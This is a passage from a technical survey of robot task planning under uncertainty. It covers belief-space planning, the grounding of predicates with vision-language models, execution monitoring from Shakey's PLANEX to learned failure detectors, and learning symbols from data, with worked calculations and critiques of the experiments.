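The classic version of this approach dates from 2013. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, gave a robot planner fluents that describe the robot's belief instead of the world. For example, BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05) means that the cup is in the cupboard with probability greater than 0.95. For an object that could be in several locations, they define three such fluents:

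- BLoc(l, ε): the object is at location l with probability at least 1 − ε.
- MLLoc(l): l is the object's most likely location.
- BVLoc(ε): there is some location where the object is with probability at least 1 − ε.

The third lets the planner aim to find out where something is before anyone can predict which location it will turn out to be.

Each fluent comes with a test on the belief state, so actions can have belief fluents as preconditions and effects. Looking at l and seeing the object there has the effect BLoc(l, ε), provided that BLoc(l, ε′) held beforehand. If the look misses a present object with probability p_fn and reports an absent one with probability p_fp, then

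ε′ = ε(1 − p_fn) / (ε(1 − p_fn) + p_fp(1 − ε)).

With p_fn = 0.2, p_fp = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this comes to about 0.30. The robot must be at least 70% sure before a positive look to be 95% sure after it. The planner works backwards from the goal in this way until it reaches a condition that the current belief satisfies.

The robot can't know in advance what it will observe. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez let the planner assume any possible outcome, but an outcome with probability p adds −log p to the cost of the plan, so the plans are optimistic without depending on extreme luck. After each step, the robot updates its belief and replans if the old plan can no longer work from that belief.

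Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez trace one run with three locations, numbered 0 to 2. The goal is to believe with probability above 0.95 that the object is at location 0. Looks have the error rates above, and an attempt to move the object fails 20% of the time and leaves it where it was. The first plan is to look at location 0 twice and see the object both times, which would raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.965. The run went differently. Applying the update rule to the events they describe gives these beliefs:

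| Event | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Looks at 0, sees nothing | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Looks at 2, sees nothing | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Looks at 0, sees nothing | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Looks at 1, sees the object | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Moves the object from 1 to 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Looks at 0, sees the object | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

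The robot made four plans before it succeeded. The delivery robot that left a parcel taped to its gripper would have stopped at the second-to-last row, because its program treated the action as proof of the result. In this example, the move alone can never raise the belief above 0.8, so the robot has to look before it can stop.

That protection depends on two numbers set by hand, the threshold θ and the assumed failure rate. With θ at 0.7, the robot would have stopped at 0.75 without the final look. With θ at 0.95 and an assumed failure rate of 1%, a robot that was certain where the object started could stop as soon as it had issued the command. The predicate would then be ungrounded again, despite the reported probability of 0.99.

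Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez demonstrated the full system in simulation and on a PR2 robot. The system represents uncertainty about an object's position as a "shadow", a volume intended to contain the whole object with probability 1 − ε. BIn holds if the shadow fits inside the target region. The robot looks only as much as the goal requires. In one run, it moved a cup to the left side of a table and finished with a precise estimate of that cup's position and a vague estimate for a second cup it didn't need.

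The robot's confidence accounts only for the errors that its model includes. The system assumes that it always identifies objects correctly, so its confidence that it has the right cup would not change if somebody swapped two identical ones. It also discards any detection that is very unlikely given its current belief. A rule of this kind made ispace's lander reject a working altimeter.

### Planning with a vision model's probabilities

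Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez needed the shapes of their objects in advance. A vision-language model can answer questions about objects that nobody has modelled, and the probabilities it assigns to its answers look like a ready-made belief state. Azran and colleagues built a system on this idea called RoVLaP, short for Robust Vision-Language Planning. It works in six steps:

1. **Ask.** For each fluent, the program asks the model a question and scales its "yes" and "no" probabilities into a reading p. If "unknown" is the likeliest answer, p is 0.5.
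2. **Pool.** It combines the reading with its existing belief β by adding log-odds: logit(β) ← logit(β) + logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the same as multiplying the odds. A reading of 0.5 changes nothing.
3. **Combine.** It multiplies the beliefs about single fluents, as if they were independent, to get a probability for each complete state. It removes states that break the rules of the domain and rescales the rest.
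4. **Select.** It takes the most likely states, one after another, until their total probability reaches θ.
5. **Plan.** It looks for a conformant plan, meaning one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every selected state. If there is none, it lowers the threshold until it finds one.
6. **Act.** The robot carries out the plan, with a new image and a new update after each action. It replans if an action might be unsafe in one of the selected states, if those states have become too improbable, or if the plan runs out. The loop ends when the believed probability of the goal reaches θ.

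Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.6 to holding(book) and 0.95 to open(cabinet). The four possible states then have probabilities of 0.57, 0.38, 0.03 and 0.02. With θ at 0.9, the program selects the first two, in which the cabinet is open and the robot may or may not be holding the book. In the experiments, the plan for such a case was to try placing the book on the shelf, which has no effect if the gripper is empty, and then to fetch the book and place it. When a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opened the cabinet first, which does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere.

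The published loop updates the belief only from readings, not from the expected effects of actions. This rules out the ungrounded predicate, because issuing a command never counts as evidence. It also makes the belief slow to change. If three readings of 0.2 have lowered in(apple, bowl) from 0.5 to 0.015 and the robot then puts the apple in the bowl, three readings of 0.8 only bring the belief back to 0.5, and it takes three more to pass 0.95. If a lid hides the apple and every reading is 0.5, the belief stays at 0.015.

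Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on simulated household tasks from the ViPlan benchmark, without the information that the benchmark normally supplies about objects out of view. They compared it with two other ways of using the same model, GPT-4.1. One turned the model's answers into true-or-false facts for an ordinary planner, and the other had the model write the plan itself.

| | Simple | Medium | Hard |
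|---|---|---|---|
| RoVLaP, success | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| True-or-false facts, success | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Model writes the plan, success | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Calls to the planner per trial, RoVLaP | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Calls to the planner per trial, true-or-false facts | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.3 |

These differences are large, but they come from few trials. The paper reports only percentages, and the smallest trial counts that would produce them are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard. With those counts, RoVLaP succeeded in 27 of 38 trials and true-or-false grounding in 9. The overall gap is too large to attribute to chance. The medium-task result of 8 successes to 3 is less convincing on its own, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in eight.

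The selection of tasks also favours RoVLaP somewhat. Azran and colleagues left out the task families in which the conformant planner hung without returning a plan or a failure. They attribute the hangs to the third-party planner, and they excluded tasks based on whether the software ran, not on which method performed better. But a household robot that relied on this planner would have been stuck in those tasks, while one with an ordinary planner might not have been.

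It is also unclear which part of RoVLaP produced its advantage. On simple tasks its first plan was valid in 66.7% of trials, compared with 40.0% for the method that used true-or-false facts. On medium and hard tasks the two methods tied, at 50.0% and 22.2%. Much of the advantage on longer tasks must therefore come from after the first plan, when RoVLaP carried its belief over from image to image. An experiment that pooled the readings but planned from the single most likely state would have shown whether the gain came from pooling or from planning with probabilities. The results also don't show how many of RoVLaP's failures were false successes, in which the believed probability reached θ and the robot stopped before the task was done.

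### What the guarantee assumes

Azran and colleagues prove two results about when RoVLaP's plans will work. The first depends on the robot's total error, which is the sum of the distances between its belief in each fluent and the truth (0 or 1). If the total is less than θ, the true state is among the selected states, so the plan works from that state as long as actions have their modelled effects. For example, if θ = 0.95, twenty fluents that are each off by 0.04 are within the limit because their total error is 0.8. But if the robot assigns a probability of 0.97 to one false fluent, that error alone exceeds the limit.

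The second result says that the errors will shrink with enough readings. It assumes that whenever a fluent is visible, the model gives the correct answer a probability at least γ higher than the incorrect one. If every fluent is visible in at least a fraction ρ of the images, the true state is sure to be among the selected ones after T updates, where

T > (ln |F| − ln θ) / (ρ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))).

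For 20 fluents, θ = 0.95, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, this requires 31 updates. The result concerns repeated readings of an unchanging state.

Azran and colleagues' theorem assumes that every reading of a visible fluent gives the true value a probability above 0.5. This condition is much stronger than their description of it suggests. They call it weaker than error-free true-or-false grounding, and write that the model only has to be "persistently better than a random guess" on visible fluents. But a program that rounded those readings at 0.5 would never be wrong about a visible fluent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the mistake that motivates the paper, in which the model misidentifies a radio as a held book, because that reading gives the false value the higher probability.

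A more realistic condition could support a similar result. Suppose the model assigns the truth a probability of 0.8 in three images out of four and 0.2 in the fourth. The average log-odds still favour the truth, so the belief will approach it as images accumulate if the errors are independent from one image to the next. That independence is hard to achieve when a robot takes several pictures of the same scene.

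### Three looks at one radio

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is holding the book, and takes three pictures with the radio behind its gripper. The model returns 0.8 each time. Each reading multiplies the odds by 4:

| Readings of 0.8 | Odds | Pooled belief | Belief if all readings share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.985 | 0.8 |

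With θ at 0.95, the third picture is enough for the agent to conclude that the goal has been achieved. But if the same radio, from the same angle, would produce the same answer every time, the second and third pictures add no evidence, and the belief should have stayed at 0.8. The pooled belief implies a 1.5% risk of error when the real risk is 20%.

Repeated looks can justify only a limited degree of belief that a condition is true. Suppose that in a fraction c of the cases where the condition is false, something about the scene makes the detector read "true" on every look. A run of "true" readings of any length then has a probability of at least c if the condition is false and at most 1 if it is true. With a prior of 0.5, the justified belief can therefore never exceed 1/(1 + c). If c is 0.1, the limit is 0.91, and no number of looks from the same position can justify stopping at θ = 0.95.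 Justifying that threshold requires c to be below about 5%. The pooling rule has no such limit, so its estimate will pass any θ below 1 if the detector keeps reading "true".

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez note that the errors of real sensors are seldom independent, but they consider the independence assumption accurate enough for planning. That may be true when the robot can correct a poor plan later, but there is no later step after the goal test. The same problem affects their planner's first plan in the three-location example, which is to look twice at the same place. If an object resembling the target were there, the second look would add no information, and the belief should stay at 0.77 instead of rising to 0.965.

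RoVLaP is partly protected because it takes one picture after each action, and the robot has often moved in between. Once the robot drives away from the radio, the radio is no longer behind the gripper. Moving helps less when the object itself causes the error, as with a box that looks like a book from every side. A designer could do better by counting only one reading per viewpoint, or by adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as one that measures how far the gripper has closed. RoVLaP's planner doesn't choose where to look, and Azran and colleagues leave that to future work. A planner that did choose might favor views that make the goal look achieved.

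The paper's safety theorem has the same weakness, because it assumes that the robot's belief is the true probability. Under that assumption, RoVLaP's risk of taking an action whose preconditions are false is at most 1 − θ, whereas a planner that trusts only the most likely state runs a risk of 1 minus that state's probability. The theorem shows that planning for several states is safer if the belief is right, but not how often the belief is right.

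### Beliefs without calibrated numbers

Because the probabilities are hard to trust, some systems don't use them. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) allows a predicate three values: known to be true, known to be false, and unknown. The program represents these values with two ordinary fluents, "known true" and "known false", and a predicate is unknown when neither holds. An unseen fact therefore doesn't become false by default, as it would under the closed-world assumption.

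Looking is again an action, with the precondition that the answer is unknown. The planner splits each look into two versions, one that finds the cup empty and one that finds it full, and can plan with whichever one helps reach the goal. If the robot looks and finds the opposite, it replans. It stops when every condition in the goal is known to be true.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in an artificial environment made of real photographs, where each action leads to a new picture. The environment also supplied facts that a picture doesn't show, such as whether the robot is holding something. In ten runs per task, the system succeeded 100% of the time at moving cups in plain view, 80% at clearing a drawer whose contents were hidden, and 70% at finding sealed boxes, weighing them and throwing away the empty ones. The best alternative, a language model planning from written descriptions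 of the images, succeeded in 100%, 10% and 0% of runs. The team also demonstrated the system on a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which inspected three cups from above and removed the empty ones, but they gave no success rate for this.

The gap on the two harder tasks shows the value of tracking which facts are unknown. But the planner assumes that observations are exactly right, and a known fact never becomes unknown again. The planner can schedule a look only when the answer is unknown, so it can't look again at a cup that the model has wrongly classified as empty. Only a chance reading during some other action could correct the error. RoVLaP's gradual belief at least allows a later reading to count against an earlier one.

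One of the prompts could lead to such an error. It asks the model to decide whether a container is empty and includes the hint that the model might see "only a single color inside", which also describes a white cup full of milk. If the model labels that cup empty, a more elaborate belief state would only make the robot more confident in the wrong label.

*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2026) represents a robot's beliefs partly in words. A large vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra in the main experiments, writes down the likely locations of objects, for example that an apple is "possibly on the brown table". The robot can use this belief to plan, but before it may pick up the apple, a perception tool has to replace the words with a measured position, so the plan must include a "detect" action first. Other tools have to confirm that the grasp and the movement are possible.

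In one run on a real robot, the apple stood behind a toy penguin. The first detection found 303 pixels of apple, only one of which had a depth measurement, so the system did not accept a position. The model then wrote that the apple was probably behind the penguin, had the robot move the toy, and ran the detection again. It found 1,136 pixels, 693 of them with depth, and the robot picked up the apple. A true-or-false detector might have returned "true" for the first image, and the robot would have reached for the apple with only one depth measurement.

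TAMPAgent succeeded in 77.2% of attempts in a simulated kitchen, with 20 attempts at each of nine tasks. Two systems with the same model and tools but no belief-space planner succeeded in 57.2% and 61.1%. The difference came from tasks in which something hid the apple or stood in the way. All three systems always succeeded when the apple was in plain view, and they also tied on three tasks that required searching several rooms. On a simulated G1 humanoid, with an older model and 30 attempts per system, TAMPAgent succeeded in 53.3% of attempts and the one system compared with it succeeded in 6.7%.

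Without calibrated probabilities, TAMPAgent had no meaningful θ and so no principled point at which to stop searching. It sometimes kept searching when it could already have acted, and Mishra and colleagues attribute most of its timeouts to this.

The success rates also depend partly on the system's own judgement. In simulation, an attempt counts as successful when the planner confirms from its observations that the apple is on the plate, so a false success would raise the score. On the real robot, a human operator decides whether the task succeeded, but the planner has no direct measurement of whether the gripper is holding anything. After each pick, the model's output, based on the images, is that the gripper is holding something, and the program records this in the belief as the model's judgement.

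## Checking during and after execution that a plan worked

An agent that states its goal as a probability usually has to observe the result before it can stop, because acting alone rarely makes it sure enough. If an agent instead stores facts as true or false, it needs a separate program to make it check. That program's job, called execution monitoring, is to compare what the plan should have achieved with what the robot senses, during and after execution.

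### PLANEX and the triangle table

One of the earliest monitors ran on Shakey. STRIPS produced the plan, and a second program, PLANEX, carried it out and chose the next action after each step. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explain the method with a plan for fetching a box. The robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. In simplified notation, PLANEX stores the two-step plan like this:

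| | True from the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1: go through the door to room 2** | in(robot, room-1), door(room-1, room-2) | | |
| **Step 2: push the box through the door to room 1** | in(box, room-2), door(room-1, room-2) | in(robot, room-2) | |
| **Goal: a box in room 1** | is-box(box) | | in(box, room-1) |

Fikes and colleagues call this a triangle table. Each row lists the facts that a step or the goal needs, and the columns show where those facts come from. To find out whether the robot can start at a given step, PLANEX takes that step's row and all the rows below it. It leaves out the columns for that step and any later ones, because the rest of the plan will supply those facts. What remains is called a kernel:

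| Kernel | Facts it contains | What PLANEX does if all are true |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | is-box(box), in(box, room-1) | Stops |
| Step 2 | in(robot, room-2), in(box, room-2), door(room-1, room-2), is-box(box) | Pushes the box |
| Step 1 | in(robot, room-1), in(box, room-2), door(room-1, room-2), is-box(box) | Goes through the door |

Step 1, walking through a door, doesn't require a box, but its kernel includes in(box, room-2) because the rest of the plan would fail without the box there.

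PLANEX tests the goal kernel first, then works backwards through the earlier kernels until it finds one whose facts it can all prove from the stored model of the world. It carries out the step for that kernel and searches again. If somebody has already moved the box and the model includes this, PLANEX stops at once. If the robot returns to room 1 without the box, the kernel for step 1 is true again, so the robot goes back for the box. If no kernel is true, STRIPS makes a new plan.

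Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, traces how an early version should cope with a model that contains several errors. The task is to push three boxes together. The model gives box 1 the wrong position, omits box 5 and lists a closed door as open. Fikes presents the following as the behaviour he anticipated, not as a recorded run:

1. The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into box 5. It backs away, takes a picture and adds box 5 to the model. PLANEX then repeats the step.
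2. The robot arrives where box 1 should be and touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the position. PLANEX can now prove that box 1 is already next to box 2, so it skips the first push.
3. The robot finds the door closed. No kernel is true, and STRIPS makes a new plan to fetch box 3 through two other doors.
4. PLANEX returns to the original plan for the last push and reports success.

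The robot corrected each error because it happened to touch or see the object involved while running its movement routine. PLANEX itself checks only the model. If the model had wrongly placed box 1 next to box 2 from the start, PLANEX would have skipped both steps that involve box 1, and it could have reported success with box 1 still on the other side of the room.

### Deciding what to look at

Later planners often kept this separation between monitoring and sensing. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) describes a planner that monitors execution, but he assumes that new information arrives as predicates. This leaves out the difficult part, which is getting predicates from sensor data.

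*Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans* (Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi, 1986) describes a program that goes through a finished plan and uses the preconditions and effects of the actions to insert perception requests, which are instructions to sense something at a particular point. The program also generates the sensor values that the robot should get if the plan is working. For pick(apple), such a program might have the robot look for an apple-sized object on the table beforehand and measure the gap between its fingers afterwards. A gap of about seven centimetres would confirm the grasp, while a gap of zero would mean the gripper had closed on nothing.

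If every reading matches, the program concludes that the plan has worked. That conclusion is less reliable when something other than the intended condition could produce the same reading. For example, an orange would hold the robot's fingers apart just as well as a wrench. A list of expected readings also can't cover everything that might go wrong. A finger sensor can correctly indicate that the robot is holding a wrench without detecting that another tool has floated away. In *Telerobot Task Planning and Reasoning*, which sets out what robots would need in order to service satellites, Atkinson therefore also calls for the ability to notice events that nobody predicted.

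General knowledge gives an agent more to check. The traditional method compares the state that an action should produce with the state computed from sensor data. *Semantic Knowledge-Based Execution Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti, 2007) added facts about what each kind of place normally contains. In a second paper that year, Bouguerra and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves into a room it believes to be an office. The robot should then see a desk and a chair, even though neither is listed among the action's effects. If it sees a bathtub instead, it may have gone through the wrong door.

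In 2008, Bouguerra and colleagues tested two versions of the method in simulation and on real robots. One assumes that actions have predictable effects and that sensing is reliable, and the other uses probabilities. The difference matters when the robot fails to see an expected desk. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it is in the office, and that it sees a desk 85% of the time in an office and 10% of the time elsewhere. Failing to see one multiplies the odds that it is in the office by 0.15/0.90, which lowers the probability from 90% to 60%. The robot then has good reason to look again, whereas a program that trusted its sensors completely would conclude that it was in the wrong room.

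Ola Pettersson's 2005 survey of execution monitoring in robotics divides monitors into three classes taken from industrial fault detection. Analytical monitors compare readings with the predictions of a mathematical model, data-driven monitors learn from recorded data, and knowledge-based monitors reason with symbolic descriptions. PLANEX and the semantic checks are knowledge-based, and the learned checkers that robots increasingly use are data-driven.

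### Assume, check, or check independently

After an action, a program can assume the effect has occurred, check it with the sensor that guided the action, or check it with an independent sensor. For example, a robot might use an overhead camera to find a bowl and place an apple in it, with a scale under the bowl as the independent sensor. The camera's rule for deciding whether the apple is in the bowl compares only their horizontal positions.

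| Fault | Assume the effect | Check with the camera | Check with the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple falls on the floor on the way to the bowl | Unnoticed | Revealed | Revealed |
| The camera software mistakes a round mat for the bowl, and the apple ends up on the mat | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Revealed |
| The camera software mistakes an orange for the apple | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Revealed only if the weight is wrong for an apple |
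| The apple is on top of an upside-down bowl | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |

Assuming that the action had its intended effect leaves in(apple, bowl) ungrounded, so it can't show whether the plan worked. The camera catches an accident that happens after it has located the objects, but it repeats its own mistakes, just as three pictures of the radio behind the gripper gave no more evidence than one. The scale fails for different reasons, so it catches the error involving the mat. Even the scale misses the problem with the upside-down bowl, because the predicate is mislabeled. The scale also makes its own errors, such as missing an unusually light apple.

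### When a check pays

A check takes time, and its result may be wrong. Whether it is worth making depends on seven quantities:

- p, the probability that the action has failed;
- m, the probability that the check misses a failure;
- f, the probability that the check rejects a success;
- C, the cost of the check;
- L, the cost of an unnoticed failure;
- R, the cost of putting right a failure that the check catches;
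- A, the cost of responding to a false alarm.

Without a check, the expected cost is pL. With one, it is C + p(mL + (1 − m)R) + (1 − p)fA. The check therefore pays when

p(1 − m)(L − R) > C + (1 − p)fA.

The left side is the expected loss the check prevents by catching failures, and the right side is the loss from running the check, including its false alarms.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report realistic error rates for Guardian, a vision-language model they trained to detect robot failures. On four test sets it recognised 91% of successful actions and 76% of failed ones, so f = 0.09 and m = 0.24. Each check takes 4.3 seconds on a data-centre processor. Suppose a retry takes 20 seconds whether or not the robot needs it, and an unnoticed failure wastes 300 seconds because a person has to discover and fix it. Checking then saves time on average if the action fails more than about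 2.8% of the time. If it fails 10% of the time, checking cuts the expected time lost per action from 30 seconds to about 15.

The check is less useful if a needless retry can do damage. A robot that tries to put a cup on a stack when the cup is already there may knock the stack over. If a false alarm also wastes 300 seconds, the check saves time on average only when the action fails more than 13% of the time.

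The same checker is less useful for a robot that seldom fails. If the robot fails at 50% of its actions, correct alarms follow 38% of actions and false alarms follow 4.5%. If it fails at 10%, the figures are 7.6% and 8.1%, so more than half the alarms are false. Longer plans also make at least one false alarm more likely. If a robot completes six steps correctly and Guardian's errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that Guardian rejects at least one step.

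### What happened when researchers added a checker

Pacaud and colleagues also measured whether checking helps a robot finish its tasks. In their system, a language model divides an instruction into steps and a learned controller carries them out. The checker assesses the plan before the robot starts. After each step, it compares images from before and after the movement with a description of what the step should have done. When it reports a failure, the system feeds the checker's explanation back to the language model and tries again, up to three times.

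Training a checker requires many examples of failure, which are slow and sometimes unsafe to collect. Pacaud and colleagues created most of their failure examples by altering successful runs. In a simulator, they changed the robot's movements so that, for example, it missed the object or never closed its gripper. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. The resulting dataset has more than 36,000 examples, including successes.

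They then compared four versions of the system. One had no checker. Another used the vision-language model on which Guardian is based, without any training on robot failures. The remaining two used the trained model, which either answered immediately or wrote out its reasoning first, and the version that reasons first is Guardian proper. The simulation covered ten tasks with 100 attempts each. On a real robot arm, the tasks were putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups. The arm made 20 attempts at each under normal conditions, and 20 more in which a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. Adding up the three real tasks gives these results:

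| Checker | Simulation | Real arm, normal | Real arm, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Untrained | 49% | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Trained, answers immediately | 51% | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 54% | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

When the arm was undisturbed, the untrained checker reduced its successes on all three tasks, from 15 to 12 with the food, from 10 to 9 with the fruit and from 9 to 7 with the cups. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. The total drop, from 34 to 28, could easily be chance, so the harm is less certain than the benefit under disturbance, where the checker nearly tripled the number of successes.

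Low accuracy doesn't fully explain the pattern. The untrained model was right 73% of the time on recordings from the same type of arm, running the same controller, and only 65% of the time on simulated ones. Yet using it as a checker lowered success on the undisturbed arm and raised it slightly in simulation. The inequality above suggests two other explanations. The robot failed more often in simulation, and more often still under disturbance, so the checker had more real failures to catch. Needless retries may also have done more damage on the real arm, though the experiment didn't measure their effect.

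Guardian's improvement under disturbance, from 9 successes to 38, is far too large to be chance. Some of it probably comes just from being able to try again, because the version without a checker had nothing to trigger a retry. A comparison with a version that retried at random would have shown how much the checker's verdicts contributed. The results for individual tasks show that detecting a failure is only useful if the robot can correct it. In simulation, Guardian raised success at sliding a block to a target from 7% to 31%, but success at closing a grill rose only from 11% to 18%.

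Guardian was worst at detecting the failures most relevant to goal predicates, those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state, such as an apple beside the bowl. It caught only 61% of these, compared with 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed and 89% of those in which the gripper missed. Even with a miss rate m of 0.39, the check is still worth running in the 20-second example once the failure rate passes about 3.5%.

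### Watching the controller instead of the scene

A monitor can also look for signs of trouble inside the controller. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which are learned controllers that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The method needs no recordings of failures and combines two signals.

The first measures how unfamiliar the situation is to the controller. Just before a controller of this kind outputs its movements, it represents the situation as lists of numbers, called features. Seligmann and colleagues compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features over the training data. For new features x, the score is

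(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is high when the features are far from the mean relative to how much they normally vary. The program computes this separately for each movement in the planned sequence and keeps the highest value.

The other signal measures whether the controller keeps changing its plan. The controller predicts a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts a new sequence, so consecutive predictions overlap. The program compares the overlapping parts and scales the difference by the robot's speed, because a change of one centimetre matters more during a slow, precise movement. A robot may replan once for good reasons, so the program averages over time, giving the previous score a weight of 0.9 and the latest difference 0.1. The program raises an alarm if either signal passes a threshold set from calibration data.

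Seligmann and colleagues tested the alarm with two controllers on six real tasks, using about 80 attempts per controller. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are correct and how many failures the alarm catches across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1. With the controller X-VLA, the combined alarm scored 1.00 on a kitchen task and 0.93 on a task with cups. With π0.5, it scored only 0.63 on the cup task. Combining the signals didn't always help. On a block task with π0.5, the combined alarm scored 0.81, while an alarm that used only changes of plan scored 0.95.

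These scores measure how well the method detects failures, not how many more tasks a robot would complete with it. The alarm also can't ground a goal predicate, because neither signal depends directly on where the apple is. A controller can fail by smoothly placing the apple beside the bowl in a kitchen much like those in its training data. It can also succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Seligmann and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state needn't lead to failure.

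The alarm needs little computation beyond what the controller already does, so it can run continuously and trigger a slower check when one is worthwhile. Suppose an action fails 2% of the time, which is too rarely to justify Guardian's 4.3 seconds in the example with 20-second retries. If an alarm sounds in 80% of failures and 10% of successes, the probability of failure after an alarm is 14%, and the check is then easily worth the time. This assumes that Guardian is as accurate after an alarm as at other times. It may be less accurate, since a scene that is unfamiliar to the controller could be unfamiliar to Guardian too.

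## Predicates learned or invented from data

A robot can check its plan only if it has a detector for each condition. Writing these detectors by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to learn them from data. In some systems, people name the predicates and a classifier learns when each one is true. Other systems also invent the predicates, some of which have no human-readable name.

### Labels from actions

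A classifier for in(apple, bowl) would normally need a large set of images that people have marked true or false. In *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, Migimatsu and Bohg (2021) needed only the name of the action in each video, because the labels come from the action's preconditions and effects. If somebody puts an apple in a bowl, in(apple, bowl) is labeled false in the image from before the action and true in the image from after it. Predicates that the action doesn't determine get no label, and training ignores them.

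Migimatsu and Bohg applied this to about 133,000 videos of people handling everyday objects, using 35 predicates. They estimate that an expert can write the preconditions and effects of all the actions in four working days, whereas marking the same facts by hand would take 690 working days.

They measured the classifier's precision, the share of its "true" verdicts that match the label, and its recall, the share of "true" labels that it finds. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. Over the whole test set F1 was 0.92, but common and easy predicates such as visible(a) dominate that figure. The average over predicates was 0.65:

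| Predicate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| in(a, b) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| on(a, b) | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| open(a) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| far(a) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

About five in six of the classifier's "true" outputs for far(a) contradict the labels, even though the intended meaning of far(cup) in a goal is clear to any reader.

The labels can also be wrong, because they are assigned as if every action worked. If the apple bounces off the rim, the video still shows an attempt to put an apple in a bowl, so the image of the apple beside the bowl gets the label "true". A program that stores in(apple, bowl) because it has issued a command can be wrong for the same reason. The classifier is trained on these labels, so it can be wrong even though it examines a new image each time.

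The damage depends on what the failures look like. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded attempts fail. If the missed apples end up on the table, looking just as they did beforehand, the training data contains 1,100 images of an apple on the table, 100 of them labeled "true". The classifier should learn a probability of about 9%, well below a cut-off of 0.5. But suppose the missed apples end up leaning against the outside of the bowl, where apples are rarely found otherwise. Nearly every image of a leaning apple is then labeled "true", and the classifier learns that leaning counts as being in the bowl. It will report success for the kind of failure that the robot's action tends to produce, and a test set with labels from the same source will count those reports as correct.

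Failures are probably rare in videos of people handling household objects, but they would be common if a robot labelled its own attempts. Migimatsu and Bohg had no independent labels for the real videos, but they had them for a simulated grid world, where a classifier trained on 10,000 actions scored 0.96 and one trained on 100,000 scored perfectly. This shows that missing labels do little harm if there is enough data. The simulator produced each "after" image by applying the action's stated effects, so no action failed and the experiment didn't test the effect of wrong labels.

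### Symbols built from skills

Another approach starts from the robot's skills, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a bottle, and works out which symbols a planner needs in order to use them. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, introduced the idea, and they developed it at length in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018). They define a symbol as the name of a test that the robot can run on its current state, and of the set of states that pass the test. The construction goes as follows:

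1. Each skill o has an initiation set I(o), which contains the states in which the robot can start it.
2. Each skill also has an image. Im(Z, o) is the set of states in which the robot might find itself after running o from some state in Z.
3. To check a plan, the planner takes the set Z₀ of possible starting states. The robot is certain to be able to run the first skill, o₁, exactly when Z₀ ⊆ I(o₁).
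4. The planner then computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), checks that Z₁ ⊆ I(o₂), and continues in this way to the end of the plan.
5. The goal counts as one last skill, which does nothing and can start only in a goal state. The plan is certain to reach the goal exactly when every check succeeds, including this one.

The checks involve only the starting set, the initiation sets and the images, so symbols for those sets are sufficient to evaluate any plan made from these skills. They are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions.

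A skill's image, the set of states it can reach from a given set of starting states, can be too complicated to represent, so the method relies on skills with a simple structure. Some skills end in the same set of states wherever they start, so one symbol for that set, called the effect set, is enough. Others change only part of the state. Putting an apple in a bowl doesn't move the lamp, so the planner combines the skill's effect with its existing information about the lamp.

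Konidaris and colleagues illustrated their method by hand-building symbols for a simulated playroom, which the agent senses as 33 continuous numbers. An ordinary planner then used the symbols to solve the task in milliseconds. They also had a physical robot learn its own symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One of these symbols indicates that a cupboard door is open, which determines whether the robot can pick up the bottle inside. The robot has only a test for whether the symbol holds, but the researchers could interpret the symbol from a visualisation of the states it covers.

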